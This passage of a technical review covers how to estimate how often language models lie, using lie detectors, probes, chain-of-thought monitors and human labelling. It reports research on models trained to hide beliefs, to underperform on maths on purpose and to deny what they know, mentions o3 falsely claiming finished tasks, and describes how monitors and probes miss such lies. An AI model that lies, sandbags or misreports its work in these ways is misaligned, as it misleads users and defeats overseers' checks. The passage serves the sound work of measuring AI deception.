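In another experiment, the researchers varied the number of positive book reviews and kept everything else in proportion, which changed the mix of positives much as the mix of lies changed in the invented example. The corrected methods became less accurate, while plain averaging and classify-and-count became more accurate, but only by coincidence. These two methods normally overestimate the share of positives when positives are scarce. Here, most of the remaining positives were electronics reviews, which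 the classifier missed more often, and those misses lowered the estimates.

González and colleagues simulated concept shift by changing the star rating at which a review counted as positive. A classifier might be trained with two stars or more counted as positive, then tested with only five stars counted as positive. All six methods became less accurate as the difference between the two cutoffs grew. The researchers conclude that no existing method works under every kind of shift, and that there is no general way to tell reliably which kind has occurred.

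Using the uncorrected count does not solve the problem. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, showed that it can work if the classifier is properly calibrated on the training data, but only when the prevalence in the new data is the same or nearly the same. An evaluator who already knew that the prevalence had barely changed would have little need for a new estimate.

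Rare lies are also harder to measure than these experiments suggest. The covariate-shift tests never had fewer than 25% positives, so an error of two or three percentage points was small by comparison. For a model that lies in 0.5% of its answers, the same error would be several times the lying rate.

### Which assumption carries over to new data?

*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) divides prevalence estimation into two stages. In the calibration stage, people label a sample from a base dataset, which shows how the detector's scores relate to the true labels. In the extrapolation stage, the detector runs on a new, unlabeled dataset, and the researcher must assume that something about this relationship has stayed the same.

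One option is to assume label shift, where lies and honest answers each keep the same distribution of scores. The other is to assume a stable calibration curve, where an answer with a given score is as likely to be a lie as it was in validation. If the detector gives only a yes-or-no flag, a stable curve means that the share of lies stays the same among flagged answers (the detector's precision) and among unflagged answers.

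The estimated prevalence depends heavily on whether we assume that the calibration curve or the error rates stay the same. In the million-answer example, 28.7% of flagged answers and 0.10% of unflagged answers are lies. Suppose the flag rate later doubles to 2.79%. If the calibration curve stays the same, so do those two percentages, and the new estimate is 0.0279 × 28.7% + 0.9721 × 0.10%, or 0.90%. If the error rates stay the same, the estimate is (0.0279 − 0.01) / 0.79, or 2.27%.

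Wu and Resnick point out that assuming a stable curve limits how far an estimate can move. In this example, the estimate stays between 0.10% and 28.7% whatever the flag rate. Assuming stable error rates instead amplifies every change in the scores and can push the estimate to 0% or 100%.

Researchers simulated datasets in which either the score distributions or the calibration curve stayed stable, using a strong and a weak classifier. To estimate prevalence assuming stable score distributions, they used Forman's mixture model, which finds the mix of the two classes' distributions that best matches the observed scores. To estimate it assuming a stable calibration curve, they averaged the calibrated probabilities.

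| What stayed the same | Classifier | True prevalence | Mixture model | Calibration curve |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Score distributions | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Score distributions | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gave an accurate estimate when the assumption was right, but when it was wrong, the strong classifier's estimate was off by 3 to 7 points and the weak one's by 36 to 65. A better detector therefore helps even when there is enough data to make chance errors negligible.

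Wu and Resnick suggest choosing between the assumptions by asking whether the label causes the evidence or the evidence causes the label. A disease causes symptoms, which favours assuming stable score distributions. The words of a comment cause readers to judge it toxic, which favours assuming a stable calibration curve. Lies could fit either pattern, depending on the definition. The belief comes before the words if a lie is a statement that the model believes to be false, but the words determine the label if a lie is whatever a grader judges deceptive after reading the transcript.

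This reasoning does not guarantee that the curve is stable, because very different answers can receive the same score. Suppose answers about fraud and answers about failed software tests both score 0.6, but a much larger share of the software answers are lies. If software questions become more common, the share of lies among answers scoring 0.6 will rise, even though every answer would still get the same label.

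Wu and Resnick then estimated the weekly share of toxic comments on news stories on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube during 2022. They used the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, and calibrated it on about 3,500 comments from August 2021, each labelled by five crowdworkers. The gap between the estimates under the two assumptions was much larger than the sampling error. Towards the end of the year, the estimated share for Twitter/X was higher than Reddit's under one assumption and lower under the other.

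In May 2022 the Perspective API changed and began giving many comments much lower scores. The mixture model's estimates immediately dropped sharply. The calibration-curve estimates, which used a separate curve for each version of the classifier, changed only slightly. A sudden and lasting fall in toxicity on all three platforms was unlikely, so Wu and Resnick took the difference as evidence for the calibration-curve method in this application.

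They recommend that other projects do a similar check by running two independent classifiers and seeing which assumption makes their estimates agree. This could mislead if two lie detectors make the same mistakes, such as flagging the same honest answers about fraud. A more direct check is to label some of the new data and see which properties have stayed the same.

### Bounds instead of a single figure

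An evaluator who cannot defend exact error rates may still be able to defend a range for each. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) argue that researchers should report the range of results that credible assumptions allow, rather than a single figure based on assumptions they cannot justify. Economists call this approach partial identification.

In the million-answer example, the flag rate is 1.395%. Suppose the evaluator is confident only that the sensitivity on these answers is between 60% and 90% and the specificity between 98.5% and 99.5%. The estimate is highest when both the sensitivity and the false positive rate are as low as possible:

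(0.01395 − 0.005) / (0.60 − 0.005) = 1.5%

At the other extreme, a false positive rate of 1.395% would account for every flag, so the lower bound is zero. The prevalence is between 0% and about 1.5%, before allowing for chance.

Most of the width of this range comes from uncertainty about the specificity. If the specificity were exactly 99% and only the sensitivity were uncertain, the bounds would be 0.44% and 0.67%. If the sensitivity were exactly 80% and only the specificity were uncertain, they would be 0% and 1.13%. So measuring the false positive rate on current answers would narrow the range far more than measuring the sensitivity.

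Manski and Molinari's own bounds were much wider. They put the share of people infected by 6 April 2020 at between 0.1% and 51.7% in Illinois and between 0.3% and 51.0% in Italy. Fewer than 2% of people in either place had been tested, and Manski and Molinari assumed only that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, so the bounds had to allow for many undetected infections among the untested. An evaluator who can run the detector on every answer in the population avoids this problem.

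The estimate also depends on which quantity researchers bound. Manski and Molinari assumed that positive results were always correct and that 60% to 90% of negative results were correct. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, objected that this assumption guarantees some infections even if nobody tests positive, because at least 10% of people with negative results must be infected. When 10% of tests are positive, it also implies a sensitivity of 22% to 53%, which Stoye considered implausibly low. Stoye recommended bounding the sensitivity instead, and noted that the Rogan–Gladen formula extends the method to tests with imperfect specificity.

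One reason to avoid bounds on precision in lie detection is that they can assume some lying in advance. Assuming that at least 20% of flags are correct means assuming that at least 0.28% of the million answers are lies. Ranges for sensitivity and specificity leave open the possibility that the model never lied.

Wide bounds can still settle a decision if every value within them leads to the same choice. Suppose a developer will delay a release if more than 2% of answers are lies. An upper bound of 1.5% is then enough to go ahead. If the limit were 1%, the bounds would not settle the decision, and the developer would need better error rates. With a flag rate of 6%, the same assumptions would give bounds of 5.1% and 9.2%, which would justify a delay under either limit.

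Bounds were also informative early in the pandemic, when some people were speculating that Covid-19 was no deadlier than flu. Stoye assumed that the test's sensitivity was between 70% and 95% and that infection was at least as common among tested people as among untested ones. By mid-April 2020, these weak assumptions were enough to show that the share of infected people who died in Italy was well above the figure for flu.

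An evaluator needs a credible minimum for the sensitivity to put an upper bound on the prevalence, but doesn't need to know the specificity. If all the flags were correct and the detector caught at least 60% of lies, the prevalence would be at most 1.395% / 0.60, or 2.3%. Any false alarms would make it lower. With the same range for specificity as before, lowering the minimum sensitivity from 60% to 40% raises the upper bound from 1.5% to 2.3%, and lowering it to 20% raises the bound to 4.6%. A minimum based on blatant lies may be far too high for a model that tells subtle ones.

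## How stable are the error rates of lie detectors for language models?

Researchers have tested lie detectors on many kinds of lies, and the error rates varied far too much for the correction to be reliable. In June 2026 Cooney and colleagues published one of the most careful tests, which includes evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

### Lies on instruction and lies after training

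The researchers produced lies in two ways. One was to prompt a model to lie about trivia. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which suggests that it had learned the answer. The model then answered each question twice, once after a prompt encouraging honesty and once after a prompt encouraging a lie, for example through a direct order, pressure or a role to play. The test set has about 5,000 answers, and the researchers ran the test on 31 open-weight models.

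The other way was to train models to lie without being told to. The researchers wrote a prompt describing a hidden behaviour, collected a model's answers under that prompt, and trained the model on lightly edited versions of those answers with the prompt removed. They made 13 such models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. For example, some believe the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately get maths questions wrong when asked in English.

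To check that these models were lying, the researchers kept only answers whose written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They also tested whether the belief affected unrelated tasks. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should use feminine forms when translating her diary entry into French. The gender models acted on their belief in 60% of such cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

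Most results are reported as balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The table shows Youden's J, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, for three detectors. The Apollo probe is trained on activations recorded after instructions to be honest or deceptive. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activations as the model answers a question about whether it has just lied. The monitor is GPT-5.5 Pro reading the transcript.

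| Model tested | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe | Monitor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.5 27B, prompted | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, prompted | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Both, trained to lie (median) | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 4 31B, prompted | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Kimi K2.6, prompted | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.70 |

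On the models trained to lie, the Apollo probe was barely better than chance. Suppose an evaluator measured its error rates on prompted lies from the two Qwen models, where J averages 0.79, and then applied it to the trained versions. Even if the false positive rate had stayed the same, the corrected estimate of how often they lie would be only about a twentieth of the true rate. A fourth detector, based on the probabilities of a model's replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after it gives an answer, did no better than chance on the trained models.

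The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When the researchers gave an untrained Qwen 3.5 the gender secret in a prompt, the Did-You-Lie probe worked well, with a J of 0.70, but the Apollo probe was at chance. The Apollo probe therefore fails on this kind of lie whether the model was prompted or trained to tell it, while training seems to cause the Did-You-Lie probe's failure.

Small changes in a detector's design can also change its error rates. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the Did-You-Lie probe had a J of 0.74 when the follow-up question was whether the model had lied, and 0.46 when it was whether the model had been honest.

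An evaluator cannot rely on a model's confession either. The researchers asked models about four hidden behaviours that the models had not been trained to have, with 40 questions on each. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for the two Qwen models.

### A threshold that works on ordinary answers

Cooney and colleagues set their thresholds to give a 1% false positive rate on ordinary responses to Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. The rate may be very different on other honest answers.

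In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) set thresholds the same way and tested several detectors on Liars' Bench, which contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open-weight models, in seven datasets. Some datasets use a prompt that encourages the model to lie, while others rely on pressure from the situation, for example when a user says they want to cause harm and the model denies knowing a dangerous fact. On Llama 3.3 70B, the detectors in one comparison flagged 3% to 23% of honest answers, averaged over five datasets.

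One of the benchmark's own probes did even worse on the denials of dangerous knowledge, with a balanced accuracy of 0.26. That makes J −0.48, so the probe must have flagged at least 48% of the honest answers, although its threshold was meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones.

Sensitivity also varied. A probe similar to the Apollo probe flagged none of Llama's 139 lies in the same dataset, even though its AUC was 0.94. Most lies scored higher than most honest answers, but every lie scored below the threshold set on ordinary answers. An evaluator who saw only the AUC would expect this detector to work well.

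Setting a separate threshold for each dataset holds the false positive rate constant, but it requires answers from that dataset that are known to be honest. With thresholds set to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors in this comparison caught more than 47% of lies on average for any of the four models.

Mistakes in setting a threshold can also affect published figures. The developers of the Apollo probe reported a sensitivity of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code calculated the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of each answer's average score. After they corrected this, sensitivity on a role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

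### What the probes respond to

A probe learns whatever distinguishes its training lies from its training honest answers, and that may not be lying. If every training lie follows an instruction to lie, the probe can do well by detecting the instruction.

von Klinski and colleagues tested this with the role-played falsehoods described earlier, such as a conspiracy theorist's claim about the Moon landing. In the first version of the test, the false answers followed a persona prompt and the true ones followed a standard prompt for a helpful assistant. In the second version, the researchers placed both answers after the persona prompt, so the prompt no longer revealed which answer was false.

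They also tested whether probes confuse honesty with following instructions. In one example, the model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appears in round brackets, and a wrong answer, 11, in square ones. A probe that tracks truth should still rate 13 as more honest.

The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate true answers as more deceptive than false ones.

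| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth breaks the format |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facts after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a motive to deceive or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false statements of fact | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

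All five probes did well when the prompts differed, but two fell below chance when the prompt was the same. All five failed the formatting test, including those that had worked with the shared persona prompt. These results suggest that the false positive rate could rise among honest answers that break an instruction, but they do not show how many honest answers each probe would flag at a given threshold.

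Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much the wording of the training instructions affects a probe's AUC. They trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions telling the model to be honest or deceptive, the facts that followed, the layer of the model and the tokens used. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC on Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B, while the facts explained only 2.5% on Gemma. Two teams that use the same method but word the instructions differently can therefore build detectors of very different quality, so neither can safely use the other's error rates.

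Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard instructions also produced a probe that raised false alarms, flagging many harmless pieces of fiction. In another case, a prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. The model answered truthfully, but the probe still flagged the answer. The researchers suggest that the probe may react when the model is honest in a role that calls for a lie.

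When a detector flags a role-played falsehood, the flag is a false positive only if the falsehood isn't labeled as a lie in the reference data. Von Klinski and colleagues label such falsehoods as lies.

A detector can also respond to particular words. Al Zami and colleagues built one from Llama's activations as it played characters who either denied knowing things they knew or were honest about what they knew. On the dangerous questions, the detector flagged 88% of the lies, nearly all of which were denials of knowledge. But it flagged 95% of honest denials, where the model did not know the answer, and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge.

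The detector's overall false positive rate was only about 6% because honest denials, which it often flagged as lies, made up just 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. If half of the honest answers were denials, the rate would be about 48%. A chatbot that became more willing to admit ignorance would therefore appear to lie more.

### New kinds of lies

Even a probe that detects one kind of lie may miss others. Natarajan and colleagues used ten datasets to test a probe trained with the standard instructions. Its AUC was 0.98 where a prompt told the model to lie, but 0.37 on a set of questions that pressured the model to misstate facts it knew.

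Training probes on different kinds of deception helped somewhat. The mean AUC over the ten datasets was 0.69 for the standard probe, 0.72 for the best single alternative and 0.80 when the researchers picked the best specialised probe for each dataset after seeing the results. On test sets they then created for 16 kinds of deception, the probe designed for each kind beat the standard one in 12 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8. Choosing the right probe also requires knowing what kind of lies a model tells, which an evaluator of a deployed model may not know.

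Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the loss more directly by training probes on one kind of lie in Liars' Bench and testing them on others. The training lies were wrong answers the model gave to true-or-false questions after a prompt told it to deceive. With the most data and the fullest access to the model, the average AUC was 0.99 on new lies of the same kind and 0.67 on other kinds. For Llama, it was 0.49, about chance, on lies where the model chose a wrong answer to a harmful question without being told to deceive.

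Beyond about 560 training examples, probes that used the model's activations kept improving on the kind of lie they had trained on but tended to get worse on other kinds. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly learn to detect the instruction to lie. Consistent with this, the performance of Llama's probes fell least on another dataset whose prompts can also tell the model to lie.

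This matters for prevalence estimates because instructed lies are the easiest kind to collect for a validation set. Deployed models often deceive without being told to, as when o3 claimed to have finished tasks it had not completed. A sensitivity measured on instructed lies may be far too high for this uninstructed deception. The trained models in Cooney and colleagues' study are closer to deployed models because no prompt tells them to lie, but the researchers warn that their training method may still leave traces of the original prompt.

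### Detectors that did transfer

Some detectors have worked well in new settings. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography and found an AUC of 1.0 on lies about science and history. A probe trained on English lies also scored 1.0 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. When Nyoma trained a probe on one family of models and tested it on two others, the mean AUC was 0.93.

The test across subjects cannot show that the probe learned to detect lying, because every lie followed the same role-play prompt and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned this difference instead. The samples were also small, with 12 facts per subject.

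Nyoma tried to rule out some other explanations with a different detector, which measures how complex a model's activations are. Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones, and the detector still perfectly separated 20 lies from 20 honest answers. In another test, models invented their own lies to win a bluffing game, and the detector again made no mistakes, with 24 lies from one model and 11 from another. But the honest answers came from a prompt to help a teammate, so the detector could have been responding to whether the model was competing or cooperating.

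Cooney and colleagues also found that all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, and that their probes recognised lies under prompts that were not in the training data. These results are encouraging, but the lies were prompted, so the honest answers and the lies again followed different kinds of prompts.

The new probe that von Klinski and colleagues built is better evidence of transfer. Its training data included questions with an order to give the wrong answer, followed by both possible answers. For example, if the order was to always say "No" and the question was whether oxygen has the symbol O, the probe was trained to classify "Yes" as the honest answer. The probe could therefore no longer rely on obedience to the order as a sign of honesty.

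On Llama, the new probe had an AUC of 0.98 both with different prompts and with the shared persona prompt, and a perfect score on the formatting test. Its overall AUC was at least 0.90 on all three models tested. This design separates the effect of falsehood from the effect of the prompt, but only for short statements about facts the model knows. The tests do not show whether the probe would flag an honest mistake or a false claim to have run code.

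Al Zami and colleagues went further by comparing lies and honest answers with the same wording. Llama replied "I do not know the answer" falsely in 78 cases and honestly in 112. They built a detector from the difference between Llama's activations on questions it could answer and on questions nobody could answer, with the same scripted denials after both.

This detector had an AUC of 0.79 on the identical replies, above the 0.73 used as the upper limit for detectors built from random directions in the activations. It also exceeded that limit on Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. The lies and the honest replies answered different questions, so the detector's scores may partly reflect the topic. Its false positive rate was high on the wider benchmark, where it flagged 23% of honest answers as lies.

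### Monitors of written reasoning

A chain-of-thought monitor's performance depends on how much reasoning the model writes down. In Cooney and colleagues' test, the monitor had a J of 0.96 on Kimi K2.6, which writes out its reasoning, and 0.06 on Llama 3.3 70B, which does not.

The monitor's J of 0.64 on the trained models is probably too high. The researchers kept only lies where the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which excluded the lies the monitor would be most likely to miss. Its sensitivity to lies in general could be much lower.

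Sensitivity can also change when a developer releases a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's written reasoning compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, across most output lengths, and a separate OpenAI safety overview also reports a decrease relative to Sol.

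This finding suggests that a sensitivity measured on Sol may be too high for Astra. It does not provide a number for the correction, because monitorability is not the same as the sensitivity of a particular lie detector. In the million-answer example, if the detector's sensitivity fell from 80% to 40% while its specificity stayed at 99% and 0.5% of answers were still lies, the flag rate would fall from 1.395% to 1.195%. An evaluator who used the old sensitivity would estimate that only 0.25% of answers were lies, and might conclude that the new model lied half as often.

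### One flag rate, several estimates

The figures from Al Zami and colleagues show how much unstable error rates affect a prevalence estimate. Suppose each of four detectors flags 4% of a chatbot's answers. The table uses the detectors' sensitivities for Llama on Liars' Bench, averaged over the five datasets, and compares two possible false positive rates: the 1% on ordinary answers and the rate on the benchmark's honest answers.

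The persona detector compares activations from deceptive and honest characters. The knowledge detector is built from answerable and unanswerable questions, and the combined detector adds the scores of the other two.

| Detector | Sensitivity | Benchmark false positive rate | Estimate using 1% | Estimate using benchmark rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe trained on instructions | 28% | 3% | 11.1% | 4.0% |
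| Persona | 41% | 3% | 7.5% | 2.6% |
| Combined | 47% | 7% | 6.5% | −7.5% |
| Knowledge | 34% | 23% | 9.1% | −173% |

For the knowledge detector, a false positive rate of 1% gives an estimate of about 9%, while a rate of 23% gives an impossible one. So 23% is too high for this chatbot's honest answers, but 1% isn't necessarily correct. The estimate would fall to 1.6% with a false positive rate of 3.5%, and to zero with a rate of 4%.

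The persona detector appears more stable, but its two estimates still differ by a factor of nearly three. Because of rounding, a published false positive rate of 3% could also be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%. The estimated rate of lying would be 3.9% with a false positive rate of 2.5%, and 1.3% with a false positive rate of 3.5%.

The benchmark puts models in situations designed to produce lies, so its honest answers may differ from most of what a chatbot writes. Alpaca's everyday requests may be more typical, but they leave out much of what users ask for, such as long coding tasks. The sensitivity is just as uncertain, because the 28% for the probe trained on instructions is an average that includes the dataset where it caught none of the 139 lies.

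## Can labelling a sample of real traffic replace assumed error rates?

An evaluator who cannot trust error rates from a benchmark can have people label a random sample of answers from the deployment as lies or honest answers. If the labels are right, the share of lies in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the prevalence of lying. This doesn't require a detector, but a detector can still make the estimate more precise.

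### Double sampling

Tenenbein worked out how to combine the two kinds of data in 1970. A cheap classifier that makes mistakes goes through the whole population, and an accurate but expensive one goes through a random part of it. Swensen (1988), in *Estimating Change in a Proportion by Combining Measurements*, studied this design for Norwegian employment statistics, where the cheap source was government registers and the accurate one was a quarterly interview survey. For lies, the estimate is:

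prevalence = flag rate × share of lies among labelled flagged answers + (1 − flag rate) × share of lies among labelled unflagged answers

The evaluator calculates the flag rate from all the answers. In the million-answer example, a random sample of 10,000 would include about 140 flagged answers, 40 of them lies, and 9,860 unflagged answers, 10 of them lies. The estimate is 0.01395 × 28.7% + 0.98605 × 0.10%, or 0.50%. The calculation is the same as when the evaluator assumes a stable calibration curve, except that the lie rates among flagged and unflagged answers are measured on current traffic.

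The gain in precision depends on K, the squared correlation between flags and lies:

variance = prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × [(1 − K) / labelled answers + K / all answers]

When the detector has checked a million answers, the second term is tiny, so the detector reduces the variance by a fraction of roughly K. In Swensen's three constructed examples, K values of 0.40, 0.51 and 0.77 reduce the variance of an estimated change to 60%, 49% and 23% of what the survey alone would give.

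For the detector in the example, K is 0.69 when 10% of answers are lies, so using the detector improves the estimate more than tripling the number of labels would. When 0.5% are lies, K is only 0.23, because most flags are false alarms. In that case, with 10,000 labels, the detector lowers the standard error from 0.071 to 0.062 percentage points, about as much as 2,900 extra labels would.

According to *Adjusting for Misclassification* (2013), the US agricultural statistics service had assumed that its surveys classified farms without error, but its 2007 estimate of the number of farms differed from that year's census by more than sampling error could explain. Error rates can instead be estimated from data. In *Estimation from Binomial Data with Classifiers of Known and Unknown Imperfections*, Johnson and Kotz (1986) combined inspections by a test method and a standard method to estimate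 both the population share and the test's error rates.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a more general method, which also works for quantities such as quantiles and regression coefficients. For a share of lies, the formula is:

estimate = flag rate among unlabelled answers + (share of lies − flag rate) among labelled answers

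The second part measures how far the flag rate is from the share of lies, so adding it removes the detector's bias. In the example, the estimate is 1.395% + (0.5% − 1.395%), or 0.5%.

The method stays valid however bad the detector is. Suppose the detector flags every answer that contains the word "Tuesday". Because the labelled answers are a random sample, the word is on average equally common in the labelled and unlabelled answers. The two flag rates therefore cancel out, leaving the share of lies among the labelled answers. They cancel only if nobody tuned the detector on the labelled sample.

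A bad detector can still make the estimate less precise. In the example, the flag and the label disagree on 1.1% of answers, while only 0.5% are lies, so the correction varies more by chance than a simple count of lies would. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the detector a weight, λ:

estimate = share of lies among labelled answers + λ × (flag rate among unlabelled answers − flag rate among labelled answers)

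A weight of zero ignores the detector, and a weight of one gives the original method. The best weight is:

λ = covariance of lies and flags / [(1 + r) × variance of flags]

where r is the number of labelled answers divided by the number of unlabelled ones. In the example, λ is 0.28. Suppose 52 of the 10,000 labelled answers are lies and 150 have flags, a flag rate of 1.5% compared with 1.395% elsewhere. The sample seems to contain slightly too many suspicious answers, so the formula lowers the estimate from 0.52% to 0.49%.

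If the detector's flags are uncorrelated with lies, λ is close to zero. With enough labels, PPI++ is therefore never less precise than the labels alone. But evaluators estimate λ from the same labels, so this guarantee is weak when the sample contains only a few lies.

The table compares the methods when the detector has checked a million answers, 0.5% of which are lies, and people have labelled a random sample of 10,000 of them.

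| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the same labels | 0.13 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.10 |
| Labels alone | 0.07 |
| PPI++ or double sampling | 0.06 |

PPI++ and double sampling share a row because they are equivalent in large samples when the detector gives only a yes-or-no flag. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in this case, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as maximum likelihood. Swensen notes that Tenenbein had already shown that his double-sampling estimator is the maximum-likelihood estimator.

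### A comparison on LLM judges

Chen and colleagues also proved that, in large samples, the Rogan–Gladen estimator is less precise than even the original prediction-powered method unless the judge is perfect. One reason is that it divides by Youden's J. It also uses the labelled answers only to measure the judge's error rates, and makes no use of the proportion of those answers that are lies.

That comparison assumes the labelled answers are a random sample of the population of interest, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimator only requires the detector's error rates to be the same in that population as in the data used to measure them.

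Chen and colleagues ran simulations with 2,000 answers, with 1%, 5% or 10% of them labelled by people. The judge's sensitivity and specificity ranged from 60% to 80%. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from the original method. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. The lowest prevalence in the simulations was 10%, so they provide no direct evidence about rare lies.

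The researchers then used votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. With 10% of the votes as labels, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for the original method and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen.

The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, estimating the rate from the human votes alone. Each 10% sample had only about 41 to 49 votes, for which the usual formula gives an interval 23 to 26 percentage points wide. The judges were so weak that nearly all the information came from the human votes.

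### Too few lies to count

If 0.2% of answers are lies, 1,000 random answers contain about two on average. Roughly one sample in seven contains none, and roughly one in seven contains four or more, which gives an estimate at least twice the true rate. Even a sample with exactly two lies gives a 95% interval of about 0.02% to 0.72%.

Measuring this prevalence to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 31,000 labels. PPI++ would make the interval only about 6% narrower, because K is 0.11 for the detector in the example.

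### Labelling more of the suspicious answers

The evaluator can find more lies by labelling a larger share of the flagged answers than of the unflagged ones, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. Suppose 2,000 of the million answers are lies. The detector flags 11,580 answers, of which 1,600 are lies, and leaves 988,420 unflagged, of which 400 are lies. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 12 flagged answers, so the evaluator instead labels 500 flagged and 500 unflagged answers.

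Each labelled flagged answer then represents 11,580 / 500, or about 23 answers, and each labelled unflagged one represents 988,420 / 500, or about 1,977. If 69 of the labelled flagged answers and none of the labelled unflagged ones are lies, the estimate is 69 × 23.16, or about 1,600 lies, which is 0.16% of all answers.

That estimate misses the 400 unflagged lies. The evaluator has an 82% chance of finding none of them in a sample of 500 unflagged answers. Each sampled answer represents 1,977 answers, so finding one lie would raise the estimate from 0.16% to 0.36%. Unflagged answers therefore account for 96% of the variance, and labelling every flagged answer would barely reduce the standard error.

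The table compares ways of allocating 1,000 labels. In the last row, the detector uses a lower threshold, so it catches 95% of lies but also flags 5% of honest answers.

| Design | Flagged answers labelled | Unflagged answers labelled | Lies found on average | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random sample, labels alone | 12 | 988 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Random sample, double sampling | 12 | 988 | 2 | 0.13 |
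| Equal split | 500 | 500 | 69 | 0.09 |
| Best split | 167 | 833 | 23 | 0.08 |
| Best split with the lower threshold | 500 | 500 | 18 | 0.06 |

The equal split finds the most lies, but the best split gives a more precise estimate because it includes more unflagged answers. The lower threshold improves precision further because it leaves only 100 lies among the unflagged answers. Strict thresholds suited the Rogan–Gladen estimator, but here people check the flagged answers, so false alarms harm the estimate less than missed lies do.

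These standard errors also make the estimates look more reliable than they are. If none of 500 unflagged answers is a lie, up to 0.6% of all unflagged answers could still be lies by the rule of three, or about 5,900 in total. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take labels on 3,000 unflagged answers. A detector can also miss a whole category of lies, like the probe that caught none of Llama's 139 denials of dangerous knowledge, and the only way to find such a gap is to label unflagged answers.

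If the detector gives graded scores, an evaluator can use more than two groups, or give each answer its own probability of selection. Chen and colleagues outline this extension, which divides each labelled answer's contribution to the correction by its probability of selection. Every answer must have some chance of selection, however low its score. Labelling only the flagged answers would show the detector's precision and give a minimum prevalence, but no maximum.

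### Estimating very rare outputs

Researchers have also used oversampling and reweighting to study outputs too rare to find by ordinary sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often small language models produce a particular token. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model.

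Wu and Hilton's most successful approach was importance sampling. It draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then multiplies each result by the input's original probability divided by its new one. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often finds no examples of the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero. Another of Wu and Hilton's methods, which extrapolates from the model's activations, avoids zero estimates but tends to overestimate the probability.

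Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole answers. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. It gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times. To avoid generating so many answers, they altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, then reweighted the results to match the original model. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

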